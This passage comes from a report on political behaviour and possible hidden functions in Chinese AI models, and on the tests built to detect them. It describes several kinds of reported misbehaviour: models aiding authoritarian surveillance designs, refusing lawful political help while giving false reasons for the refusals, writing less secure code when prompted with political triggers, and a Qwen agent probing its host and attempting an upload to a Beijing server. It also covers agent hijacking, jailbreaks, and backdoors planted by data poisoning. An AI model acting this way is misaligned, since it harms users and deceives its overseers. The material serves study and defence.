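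Leaving has since become harder. According to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), China has restricted foreign travel by leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek since earlier in 2026. By late September, the spouses and children of some executives also needed approval to go abroad, even for short trips. New rules on exit bans, in force since 15 September, cover possible violations of industrial and technological security. Lim also cites a Bloomberg report that regulators had told Moonshot and another developer, StepFun, not to accept American capital without approval.

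A founder who wanted to train a model to resist the Chinese government would therefore do better to leave China with close family before starting the company. The new company could keep its weights, servers and engineers outside China, with no office there for MSS officers to visit. On Mannheimer Swartling's reading, Article 7 would still apply to any founder who remained a Chinese citizen. Relatives who stayed behind could also come under pressure. The company would also face demands from the government of its new country.

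Model weights can leave China more easily than the people who trained them can. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, neither the developer nor the state can control that version. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* finds that government support has contributed substantially to the growth of China's open-weight models, but warns that this support is not guaranteed to continue. If the proposed licensing rules take effect, the government will be able to block some releases before anyone abroad has a copy.

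## How do Chinese models behave in political tests?

Chinese models often refuse lawful political requests about China but accept the same requests about other countries. In one set of tests, DeepSeek's models were also more willing than most to help with repression. However, Chinese models differ widely from one another, and several Western models are also more cautious about criticising repressive governments than free ones.

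Researchers have tested how models respond when somebody with power asks for help controlling other people, and when an ordinary citizen asks for information or help that a government might dislike. A model can do badly in both situations, for example by helping the police find the organisers of a protest and refusing to help the organisers write a leaflet.

### Requests a repressive state might make

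In March 2026 Andrew Hall, a political scientist at Stanford, published *The Dictatorship Eval*, which he called the first systematic test of whether leading models resist authoritarian requests. He wrote 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarian rulers, such as building a mass surveillance system and spreading disinformation. In some scenarios the person seeking control works for a business rather than a government, and asks the model to search users' data for the company's critics, for example.

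Hall put the scenarios to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2, the only Chinese model of the five. He made the requests at six levels of difficulty. At the lowest, he asked openly. At others, he used euphemisms, spread the request over several messages or placed it in a document. At the highest, he asked for a routine change to a program, and only the surrounding code showed that the program served an authoritarian purpose.

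Other language models marked each answer out of five, and Hall rotated them so that no model marked its own answers. A mark of four or more meant the tested model had refused or meaningfully resisted the harmful part of the request. Hall had not yet compared these marks with human judgements when he published.

DeepSeek complied with nearly 80% of the direct requests and Grok with half. Claude and GPT resisted all of them, and Gemini resisted most. In one case DeepSeek designed a "Civic Responsibility Score" that rewarded citizens for sharing government content and punished them for joining unauthorised protests. When Hall spread the requests over several messages, DeepSeek complied every time, while Claude and GPT still resisted them all.

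These differences almost disappeared when the purpose was evident only from the code. All five models then complied with nearly every request. GPT-5.4 fixed a fault in a social credit database without questioning what the database was for. Claude added record-keeping to a program that identified critics of a company and gave them worse answers. In a rare exception, Claude declined to improve code for identifying political dissidents and disrupting their activities.

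An American model that refuses every blunt request may still help with routine programming at a security ministry almost as readily as DeepSeek does.

Hall also considers two arguments against treating every compliant answer as a failure. A request to "optimize citizen engagement scoring" might come from a repressive agency or from a town council that wants more people at its meetings, and the model usually cannot tell which. Some people would also rather leave such decisions to elected governments than to private companies. Hall partly accepts both points but replies that models at least need to recognise what they are helping to build. Compliance in his most blatant scenarios is hard to defend on either ground.

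Hall keeps his results on a public dashboard. *The Alignment Tax*, a post on the blog Live in the Future, gives figures it attributes to the dashboard on 20 July 2026, when the dashboard covered 20 models and a separate set of 103 scenarios at nine levels of difficulty. According to the post, DeepSeek V3.2 resisted 1% of requests and the newer V4 Pro resisted 11.7%. Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Plus and Zhipu's GLM 5.2 each resisted a little under half. Moonshot's Kimi K3 resisted 90.3%, close to the 91.3% for the leaders, Claude Fable 5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1.

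These figures are second-hand and may be unreliable. The blog contradicts itself by reporting that Meta's Llama 4 Maverick resisted no requests overall but resisted every direct request. If the figure for Kimi is roughly right, though, a model from a company subject to the National Intelligence Law can refuse repressive work about as often as the best American models. DeepSeek's low scores would then reflect its own choices more than a limit Chinese law imposes on every developer.

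### Requests from citizens

In September 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues tested the opposite situation in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote requests from an "ordinary citizen" who wants help with lawful, peaceful political activity, then changed only the location.

One test uses three versions of a request for help organising a peaceful protest against rules on registering the press. The first is set in Xi'an and Suzhou and names the Chinese government, the second is set in Tokyo and Osaka and names the Japanese government, and the third is set in two invented towns, Oakridge and Pineville. A model that is cautious about protests in general should treat all three alike, so a difference in its responses shows that the location matters.

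The full set has 216 political requests on 18 topics, including pensions, election procedures and online speech. Half are for help organising other people, for instance through a petition, strike or boycott. The other half are for help with something the citizen would write alone. Within each half, equal numbers support and oppose the government's policy. Another 12 requests, included for comparison, concern non-political activities such as a charity book drive for a library.

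Liu and colleagues sent the requests in English to four Chinese and four American models. The Chinese models refused 86.1% of the political requests about China and 24.0% of those about a foreign country. The American models refused 22.9% and 0.0%, respectively. The Chinese models refused 28.5% of the requests about invented towns, close to their rate for foreign countries, so mentioning China, rather than just any place, raised the refusal rate.

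In one example, Kimi gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers substituted Chinese cities, it refused to help and referred the user to officially approved channels.

Refusal rates varied widely between companies, which the averages don't show. ByteDance's Doubao refused most of the foreign requests as well, while the other three Chinese models refused only about one in nine.

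| Model | Refused: about China | Refused: about a foreign country | Extra refusals when the request involved organising others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 98.6% | 61.1% | +49 points |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% | −2 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 11.1% | +19 points |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8% | 12.5% | +42 points |
| Average of the four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | +27 points |
| Average of the four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | +15 points |

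#### Organising and criticising

The last column of the table tests an idea from earlier research on Chinese social media. That research found that censors often left criticism of the government online but removed posts that could help people act together. Rulers have a reason to treat the two differently, since they can learn from criticism what people are angry about, while people acting together can threaten their hold on power.

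On average, the Chinese models followed a similar pattern, refusing 59.7% of requests to organise people and 32.6% of requests for help with solitary writing across all locations. Organising raised refusals even when it supported the government, from 23.6% for writing that backed a policy to 53.7% for organising others to back it. Opposing the government added an average of 15 percentage points to the refusal rate, compared with 27 for organising.

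DeepSeek broke this pattern by refusing requests for help with solitary writing slightly more often than requests for help with organising, which suggests that the subject of China was enough to trigger most of its refusals.

It is also uncertain whether the Chinese models object to political organising in particular. Organising a book drive raised their refusals by an average of only 8 points, less than political organising did. But when Liu and colleagues used a statistical test suited to a sample of just four models, they found that this difference could have arisen by chance (p = 0.26).

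The Chinese models refused 42% of requests for help with writing that criticised a policy without trying to organise anyone, so they went further than the censors in the earlier research. The researchers then asked the models to classify the requests, to find out whether they had mistaken criticism for organising. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labelled 95.2% of the solitary political writing as not involving organising, so misunderstanding the requests does not explain why those three refused them.

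Doubao would not even classify some of the requests. It declined 62 times, and 61 of those refusals concerned political organising in China.

#### Deflection in Chinese

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese with the four Chinese models. Refusals rose by about as much as in English when a request involved organising others. But the gap in refusals between requests about China and those about foreign countries shrank from about 62 points to about 18.

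This is partly because the models deflected more often in Chinese, where 23% of their political answers held back some help without explicitly refusing, compared with 2% in English. They often did this by hedging heavily or steering the user towards official channels. Counting these partial answers as failures to help widened the gap in Chinese to about 32 points, still only about half the gap in English.

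Counting only refusals makes the models look more helpful in Chinese than they are. Someone who asks for a petition plan and gets a page about the proper complaints office may not realise that the model has declined the task. The Chinese-language results are provisional because AI reviewers classified the answers and some of their disagreements were still unresolved.

The English results also rely mainly on AI reviewers, but human judges checked a sample of 480 answers and usually agreed with the AI reviewers. By the human judges' count, the Chinese models in that sample refused 77.3% of requests about China and 21.6% of those about foreign countries.

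#### Is there a general gap between Chinese and American models?

The experiment with place names shows that Chinese models treat China differently, but not that they are more cautious than American models about politics in general. Liu and colleagues tested for this broader caution separately, using 58 harmful political requests adapted from Hall's scenarios and 58 similarly harmful requests unrelated to politics.

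The Chinese models refused 88.8% of the political requests and all of the non-political ones. The American models refused 64.7% of the political requests and 94.3% of the non-political ones. The gap between the two groups was 18.4 points larger for political requests, so the Chinese models seem especially cautious about politics.

With eight models, however, a gap of that size could easily be an accident of which models the researchers chose. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four, about a quarter produced a gap at least as large as the real one (p = 0.243). The gap also disappeared without two permissive American models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

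Rewording the question got past many refusals, and the models that refused most often were not reliably the most resistant to rewording. These refusals may discourage a casual user, but they do little to stop anyone determined to get an answer.

### Factual questions about Chinese politics

People also use chatbots to look things up, and a model can mislead them without refusing to answer. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the topics from events censored on social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. For nearly every model, they repeated all the questions in 100 separate conversations.

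When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five models from outside China refused more than 2.8%. Even excluding refusals, the Chinese models' answers were generally shorter.

About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were also completely inaccurate, meaning they left out the key facts or got them wrong, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were within that range, at about 8%, so a high refusal rate did not always come with a high rate of inaccurate answers.

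One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. Another answer, about internet censorship, left out the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites, and praised the government for managing the internet lawfully. Readers new to these subjects, such as school pupils, might not notice either problem.

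A model can also refuse a harmless question because it touches on a sensitive subject. DeepSeek declined to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall. Pan and Xu suggest that nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong may have been the reason.

Most of these results are now old. Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023, and DeepSeek's dates from 2025. The researchers sent their main set of questions through programming interfaces, and the companies' own apps may be stricter. In manual tests, Ernie Bot sometimes told a user to change the subject and then erased the conversation.

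### Similar limits in Western models

Some models made outside China also refuse to criticise repressive governments. In March 2026, the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies, including two models from DeepSeek and one from Meta. For the Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), researchers asked each model for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments in ten places.

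Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey punish criticism of the authorities. The other five places, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States, either have no such laws or hardly enforce them. The models refused 34% of the requests about the first group and 14% of those about the second. The researchers sent the requests from Australia, where none of these laws applied.

Claude Sonnet 4, an American model, refused 59% of the requests about restrictive places and 16% of the others, a larger gap than either Chinese model showed. DeepSeek-V3, one of the Chinese models, refused 35% and 7%. GPT-5.2 refused almost equally often in both groups, at 24% and 23%, and Grok 4 Fast never refused.

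The models often gave reasons that did not match their behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 declined all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, at least once on the grounds that it could not criticise any political leader in a protest, but it produced all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy. The Oversight Board warns that a model's explanation for a refusal is not reliable evidence of what caused it.

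Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four free places. Taiwan enforces no law that would explain the difference. Its dispute with Beijing may make it look like a sensitive subject in the text models learn from, but the test cannot confirm this.

The gap between free and restrictive places appeared only for some kinds of request. When asked for a yes-or-no opinion on a government or leader, the models refused 41% of the time for both groups of places. The two DeepSeek models almost never refused to give an opinion, but they were more reluctant to produce something a protester could hand out.

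For the Oversight Board's test, researchers ran copies of the models on Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, mostly on machines in the United States, and switched off those companies' content filters. They didn't use DeepSeek's own servers, so DeepSeek's refusals must come mainly from the model's weights. A foreign company that runs DeepSeek through an American provider would therefore still get some of these refusals.

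Liu and colleagues found the same tendency in American models, which refused 22.9% of the citizens' requests about China and none of those about other real countries. A developer can have innocent reasons for such caution, because a protest flyer is more dangerous to a person in Beijing than to a person in Chicago. But a model that refuses everyone also refuses exiles and foreign journalists, who may not face that danger.

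#### State media in the training text

Governments can also influence Western models without the developers' cooperation. In a 2026 study in *Nature*, Waight and colleagues found state-controlled media in the text developers use to train models. According to Liu and colleagues' summary of the study, exposure to such media can make a model more favourable in how it describes the institutions and leaders the media promote.

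A state that publishes its own account in large quantities and suppresses the alternatives can therefore affect a model built in California without anyone giving the developer orders. This would also affect Chinese models, probably more strongly when developers filter out sources that the authorities consider illegal.

Researchers who look at attitudes instead of refusals have found less difference between countries. *AuAu* (2026) tested models from the United States, the European Union, Russia and China for authoritarian attitudes, using a scale that psychologists developed for people. The scale measures submission to authority, support for harming people when an authority approves, and attachment to traditional norms. All the models showed substantial authoritarian tendencies, and country of origin did not predict how strong they were.

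They also gave 17 models a simple standing instruction to behave in an authoritarian way. Only two were robust to it. A company or ministry that runs a model from any country can thus change the model's political behaviour with a few sentences that users never see.

The results of the attitude test and the place-name experiment are consistent, because a Chinese model may be no more authoritarian than an American one in its general opinions and still refuse to help with a petition in Shanghai. The similarity in attitudes may matter more to a user who never asks about China, but the refusals matter more to a journalist who covers the country.

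### Why do two tests of DeepSeek disagree?

Hall found that DeepSeek would help a would-be dictator with almost anything, whereas Liu and colleagues found that it refused most requests about Chinese politics. Much of this contrast arises because Hall tested requests to control other people, while Liu and colleagues' place-name experiment tested requests from citizens who want to take part in politics. China's content rules give developers a strong reason to block requests from these citizens but much less reason to block requests to control others.

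That explanation is incomplete. Liu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek on 58 requests adapted from Hall's scenarios, and it refused 79.3% of them, nearly the reverse of Hall's result.

| | Hall, direct requests | Liu and colleagues, adapted requests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek model | V3.2 | Version not stated |
| Subjects | Abuse of power by governments and companies | Eight political subjects, including coups, censorship and ethnic persecution |
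| Who judged the answers | Language models, not yet checked against people | Two AI reviewers, with a human check on a sample from the citizens' experiment |
| What counted | Refusal or meaningful resistance | Refusal only; partial help counted as compliance |
| DeepSeek's result | Complied with nearly 80% | Refused 79.3% |

The scoring rules do not easily explain the reversal. Hall gave a model credit for meaningful resistance as well as for outright refusal, so his rule should have produced the higher figure for the same answers, but his figure was much lower. His AI judges may have marked harshly, but they would have had to misread most of DeepSeek's answers to produce a gap this large.

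Different versions of DeepSeek may have behaved differently, but Liu and colleagues do not say which one they used. If the July figures from Hall's dashboard are right, the newer V4 Pro was still mostly compliant, which makes a general change at DeepSeek less likely.

The wording of the requests may have mattered more. The adapted requests were short, averaging about 16 words, and dealt openly with subjects such as military coups and personality cults. Chinese developers have reason to make their models avoid these subjects no matter who raises them. Hall's scenarios also covered corporate abuses, such as biasing a chatbot's answers in favour of a drug company, which would not trigger a political warning.

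On this explanation, DeepSeek would be avoiding a subject when it refused to help plan a coup, so the refusal would not show that it objected to oppression. The explanation would also fit DeepSeek's behaviour in the citizens' experiment, where it refused requests about China whether or not they involved organising anyone. But it does not account for DeepSeek's willingness to design the "Civic Responsibility Score", an openly political project. To settle the matter, somebody would need to give both sets of requests to the same version of DeepSeek and score all the answers the same way.

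Until then, the 79.3% figure is weak evidence that DeepSeek would resist a repressive government, and Hall's result is weak evidence that it would help with every kind of abuse. A buyer concerned about either risk would learn more by testing the exact version they plan to use, in the language and on the tasks they need.

### What could cause the refusals?

The content rules are the most obvious explanation for Chinese models' behaviour, and some evidence supports this. Pan and Xu found that Chinese and non-Chinese models differed much less on 30 less sensitive questions, on topics the government allows people to discuss publicly. If the Chinese models were just less capable, they should have done comparatively badly on those questions too.

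The researchers used a version of ChatGLM from before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, and it refused far fewer questions than the Chinese models released later. The Measures may explain the difference, but this is one model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins might also explain it.

The training text probably contributes too. Decades of censorship have removed many accounts of protests from the Chinese internet, so a model that learns mainly from Chinese sources may know little about those protests. This cannot be the whole explanation. If it were, Pan and Xu would expect the language of the question to make a large difference. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models was much bigger than the gap between languages.

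A developer may also block more than the rules require if officials can punish it for a forbidden answer but seldom punish it for an unhelpful one. That would fit the refusals of solitary criticism, although Liu and colleagues point out that the effects of safety training on other subjects could have spread to politics by accident. Neither research team claims that regulation caused the behaviour it measured. They could not see the developers' training decisions or compare a model with an otherwise identical one built under different laws.

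A foreign user can learn even less about secret orders from the tests. If the MSS had told a developer to make its model refuse all questions about a particular exile group, a tester would see the same refusals as if the developer had acted on the content rules or its own caution. Claude has refused to write flyers against Xi, but nobody has produced evidence that Beijing asked Anthropic for those refusals, so it would be misleading to infer an order from the behaviour alone.

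Even if a model answers political questions freely, the state may still have interfered with its developer. Asking a public model political questions would not reveal a private version, a well-hidden function or a state demand for users' files.

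## Could a model carry a hidden function for the state?

A developer could build a hidden function into a model, and today's tests could easily miss it. But as of late October 2026, nobody had publicly demonstrated one in a released Chinese model. The two closest cases are a DeepSeek model that wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned groups that Beijing represses, and an Alibaba model that tried to send a test file to a server in Beijing. Both behaviors were more likely side effects of training than part of a deliberate plan.

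### Censorship, carelessness and sabotage

News reports and policy papers often confuse three problems. Open censorship, such as a refusal to help with a petition in Shanghai, is visible to anyone who makes the request. Careless security leaves unintended weaknesses. For example, a developer in a hurry might release a model that obeys instructions hidden in a stranger's email. A planted function is one that someone added deliberately.

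*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), a study by the American security company CrowdStrike, says DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained its models specifically to produce insecure code. However, the title of a policy brief about the study by FDD, a Washington think tank, implies sabotage: *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025).

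An accidental flaw can harm a user as much as a planted one. If a model builds a website without a password check, an intruder can get in whether or not anyone intended the flaw, and the MSS could exploit it as easily as a criminal could. But ordinary tests tend to expose carelessness, which a developer can then fix, while anyone who plants a function will try to hide it from those tests.

### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

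CrowdStrike tested the full version of DeepSeek's R1 using the published weights, so filters in DeepSeek's app or API could not affect the results. The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. They then added a phrase about the client to the model's standing instructions. Some phrases described an organisation, such as a financial institution. Others added a place or group, such as Taiwan, Tibet or the Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. These details were irrelevant to the tasks, so they should not have affected the code.

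The researchers sent every task five times with each of 121 combinations of phrases, making 30,250 requests per model. Another language model scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person independently scored 85 of the answers, and measured against those scores, the AI judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no added phrase. The figure for a Western open model was 16%, according to Lawfare, so R1's baseline was not unusually high. When the added phrase said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's figure rose to 27.2%. That is an increase of 8 percentage points, or about 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as "almost 50%". Mentions of the Uyghurs and the Falun Gong also made the code significantly less secure.

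In one example, R1 wrote sound code for processing payments. When the researchers added that the client was a financial institution in Tibet, it put secret values directly into the program, extracted users' data by an insecure method and produced invalid code. In another, they asked for a complete web app using several of the sensitive terms in the request. The app worked but never checked who was logging in, so anyone could open the administrators' page and see users' data. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws each time. When they asked for a football fan club website instead, the flaws were much milder.

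R1 also applied political censorship to a technical task, refusing 45% of the requests to write code for the Falun Gong. Western models almost always accepted these requests. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and here the reasoning often contained a detailed plan for the task, followed by a one-line refusal. No outside filter was running, so the refusals must come from the weights.

CrowdStrike could not determine why the code got worse. It suggests emergent misalignment as a possible cause, in which training a model on one narrow thing makes it behave badly in unrelated ways. DeepSeek may have trained R1 to follow the Party's line, and R1 may have learned from this to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad. That association could then lower the quality of any work involving those words. CrowdStrike did not test this explanation.

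The results fit an accident better than sabotage. A saboteur would want the flaws to appear reliably for the chosen target and to be hard for anyone else to notice. R1's worst flaws were easy for a reviewer to spot, and nearly three-quarters of its code for the Tibetan control system was not vulnerable.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. Each combination produced only 250 answers, so the 27.2% represents 68 pieces of code. With 121 combinations, a few will look bad by chance, and CrowdStrike doesn't mention correcting for this. But the same few groups kept appearing among the worst results, which is hard to explain by chance.

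### An upload attempt by Qwen

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells its own AI models to businesses and governments, reported a case in October 2026 that looked more like espionage. It had asked Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use external tools. It then examined the machine it was running on and tried to send a test file to an Alibaba Cloud storage server in Beijing, according to CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*. The attempt failed because the machine had no internet connection. The file contained only short placeholder text, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*.

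Such attempts made up fewer than one in 100,000 of the model's actions in Cohere's tests. In a service that handled 10 million actions a week, there could still be up to 100 attempts a week. Cohere, which competes with Alibaba, could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training.

Outside researchers thought the Alibaba model's attempt to send data to a Beijing server was probably left over from training. Developers train agents in thousands of simulated computer environments and reward them for finishing tasks. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* explains that if Alibaba's environments routinely stored files on the company's own cloud, the model could have learned to save files there by default.

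Critics also objected to how Cohere had searched for the cause. Cohere gave the model the beginning of a network command to complete, and some completions contained addresses of Alibaba's servers. Any model that had seen thousands of such commands in training might do the same. Cohere replied that the original attempt had happened without this prompting, and published its raw records and a script for repeating the test. According to UA.News' *Cohere says Qwen tried to contact a server in China*, one sceptic who studied them was convinced that Qwen can make up suspicious web addresses but found no confirmation of an Alibaba backdoor.

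The placeholder text supports the innocent explanation, since a function for stealing data would presumably take something valuable. But the incident undermines a common reassurance about open-weight models. Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* invites readers to run DeepSeek's weights on their own computers, monitor the network and see that no data leaves. That is a fair test of a model that only writes text, but an agent with permission to run commands can also open a connection. In Cohere's test, the machine's isolation stopped it.

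### The US government's evaluations

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, has published evaluations of several Chinese models. The evaluations mostly cover the models' abilities, careless security and overt censorship.

The harshest assessment, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, came out in September 2025 and compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It found that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from a user's task. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and gave away login details. Under a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's restrictions, R1-0528 responded to 94% of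 openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

Hartford, who makes open models with few restrictions, called the evaluation a political "hit piece". He pointed out that it contains no evidence of backdoors or stolen data. He also argued that NIST had blurred the difference between DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and weights that people run themselves. His suspicion that the evaluation was political has some basis, because the announcement quotes the Commerce Secretary saying that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous".

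However, Hartford was wrong that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models. One of the four American models was OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Hartford attributes the jailbreak results to low spending on safety training. If he is right, the results come from carelessness, which could still be dangerous to a company that lets the model read its email.

Later evaluations suggest that such weaknesses depend more on the developer than on Chinese law. Zhipu is subject to the same duty to assist as DeepSeek, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks tested worked on Zhipu's model. The model also held out longer than other open-weight models against attacks designed for it, though not as long as closed American models.

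In CAISI's evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and fewer still in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro only for ability and cost. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, covers how well Kimi K3 can attack computer systems and reports that its safeguards did not prevent it from trying.

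None of the announced findings from these five evaluations concerns planted functions. This is only weak evidence that the models have none, because the tests measured other things. CAISI also ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warned that tests of the developers' services might give different results.

### Planting hidden behaviour and removing it

Researchers have planted hidden behaviour in models to study it. According to Just Security's summary of research by Anthropic, a model could write secure code most of the time but insert subtle flaws in code for specific organisations. Extensive safety testing often fails to reveal such behaviour, and trying to train it away can make a model better at hiding it.

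Removing a refusal is easier than removing a hidden function, because an agency knows which requests to train on. A defender doesn't know what triggers the hidden function, so training may never affect it.

Planting the behaviour takes little effort. In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, made an open-weight model produce exploitable code by adding a handful of altered examples to its training data. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that the experiment cost her very little and that larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

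These experiments show that a Chinese developer could carry out an order to plant a function with few staff and little money, but not that any developer has done so. They also mean that a dishonest employee or a supplier of training data could plant one without the company's knowledge, as could a stranger who adapts the model and uploads the result under another name. If a foreign ministry found a planted function in a derivative of Qwen, it would first have to work out whether Alibaba had put it there.

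### How testers look for a hidden function

The simplest way to test for a hidden function is to change one condition at a time and compare the results, as CrowdStrike did. Such behavioural tests also work on hosted services, because the tester needs only the model's answers. CrowdStrike included Tibet and the Uyghurs in its list of test topics because Beijing's sensitivities are well known, but an agency could choose a trigger that no outsider would guess.

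Rare behaviour is hard to catch even when it has no specific trigger. Suppose a model misbehaves at random in one of every 100,000 actions, roughly the upper limit that Cohere reported for Qwen. A test with 30,250 requests, the number CrowdStrike sent to each model, would have about a 26% chance of catching the misbehaviour. A tester would need about 300,000 requests for a 95% chance.

#### Scanning the weights

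In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that checks open-weight models for three signs its researchers found in models with planted triggers, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026). First, when a request contains the trigger, the model focuses on it in isolation from the surrounding text, and its answers become much less varied. Second, the model tends to memorise the examples used to tamper with it and may reproduce them. Third, approximate versions of the trigger often work as well as the exact one.

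The scanner first extracts text that the model has memorised and picks out suspicious fragments. It then scores the fragments against the three signs and produces a ranked list of possible triggers. The tester doesn't need to know in advance what the trigger is or what it does, which is a large advantage over behavioural tests.

Microsoft warns that the scanner cannot detect every kind of backdoor. It works best when a trigger always produces the same output, such as a fixed sentence. The hypothetical coding model that sabotages one foreign ministry would probably be harder to catch, because the flaws it inserts would vary from program to program and its trigger might be the general content of the ministry's files instead of a particular phrase. The scanner also needs the model's files, so outsiders can't use it on a hosted service.

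#### Comparing two models

Researchers can also compare what happens inside two models. As a model processes text, it produces lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can break these down into features, which are recurring patterns that often correspond to a recognisable idea, such as flattery. A feature found in only one of the models may point to behaviour that nobody thought to test.

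Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, applied this method to models with different designs. They used a crosscoder, a program that learns a common set of features from two models' activations on the same text and uses those features to reconstruct each model's activations as accurately as possible. Ordinary crosscoders favour features that help reconstruct both models' activations, so they tend to miss features that only one model has.

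The researchers therefore divided the features into those for model A only, those for model B only and those that both share. The program reconstructs each model's activations from that model's own features and the shared ones, so a feature for model A only contributes nothing to the reconstruction of model B. On artificial data with known answers, this version found more of the features unique to one model than ordinary crosscoders did, though usually with more false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider the extra false alarms acceptable because missing a dangerous feature is worse for an auditor than checking a harmless one.

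The researchers compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training the program on 100 million pairs of activations from web pages and chats. They found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. In a second comparison, they found a Party-alignment feature in a small DeepSeek model and a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They could switch the model's censorship of sensitive Chinese subjects on and off by strengthening or weakening the Party feature.

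The DeepSeek model in this study was DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model than the R1 that CrowdStrike tested. DeepSeek built it on Qwen3, so the feature could have come from Qwen3, and the finding in DeepSeek does little to confirm the one in Qwen.

The Party feature also corresponds to behaviour that anyone can observe by asking about Chinese politics. The result is still promising, because the researchers had not specified what the program should look for. A hidden function would be harder to find, because it may stay inactive and undetected if its trigger never occurs in the web pages and chats used for the comparison. The method also cannot show why a feature exists, so the American exceptionalism feature in Llama is not evidence that the US government ordered it.

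### Could inspection settle the matter?

It would be easier to prove by inspection that a model has a hidden function than that it has none. If a coding model left the same kind of exploitable flaw whenever it worked on one ministry's files, and only then, it would be hard to believe the flaw was accidental. Even then, investigators would need documents or witnesses to connect the function to the MSS, and China's secrecy rules make both hard to obtain. CrowdStrike and Cohere both had the weights of the models they tested, but neither could establish why those models behaved as they did.

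A clean test result makes a hidden function less likely, by an amount that depends on how good the test is. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 of every 1,000 comparable models (5%) contain a hidden function, and that a test catches 30% of these functions and never raises a false alarm. The test will catch 15 of the 50 models and pass the other 35, along with all 950 harmless ones. Of the 985 models that pass, 35 have a hidden function, so the chance that any one of them has one is still about 3.6%, down from 5%.

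A test that catches 90% would miss only five of the 50 models. Five of the 955 models that passed, or about 0.5%, would then have a hidden function.

In general, if *p* is the chance before the test and *c* is the share of hidden functions that the test catches, the chance after a clean result is *p*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *pc*). The starting estimate matters as much as the quality of the test:

| Chance before the test | After passing a test that catches 30% | After passing a test that catches 90% |
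|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 14.9% | 2.4% |

Passing a second test that also catches 30% would reduce the 3.6% to about 2.5%, but only if the second test could find functions that the first one misses. Two tests that use lists of political trigger words would probably miss the same functions.

Real tests also raise false alarms. If the 30% test wrongly flagged 1% of harmless models, it would flag nine or ten of them along with the 15 real cases, and about four in ten alarms would be false.

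Nobody knows how often existing methods would detect a hidden function planted by a state. Researchers test their methods on functions they planted themselves, whereas an intelligence agency could test its function against every published scanner before the model's release. There is also no sound way to estimate how likely a model is to contain such a function before scanning it, since nobody has confirmed a case.

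### Would a state choose this route?

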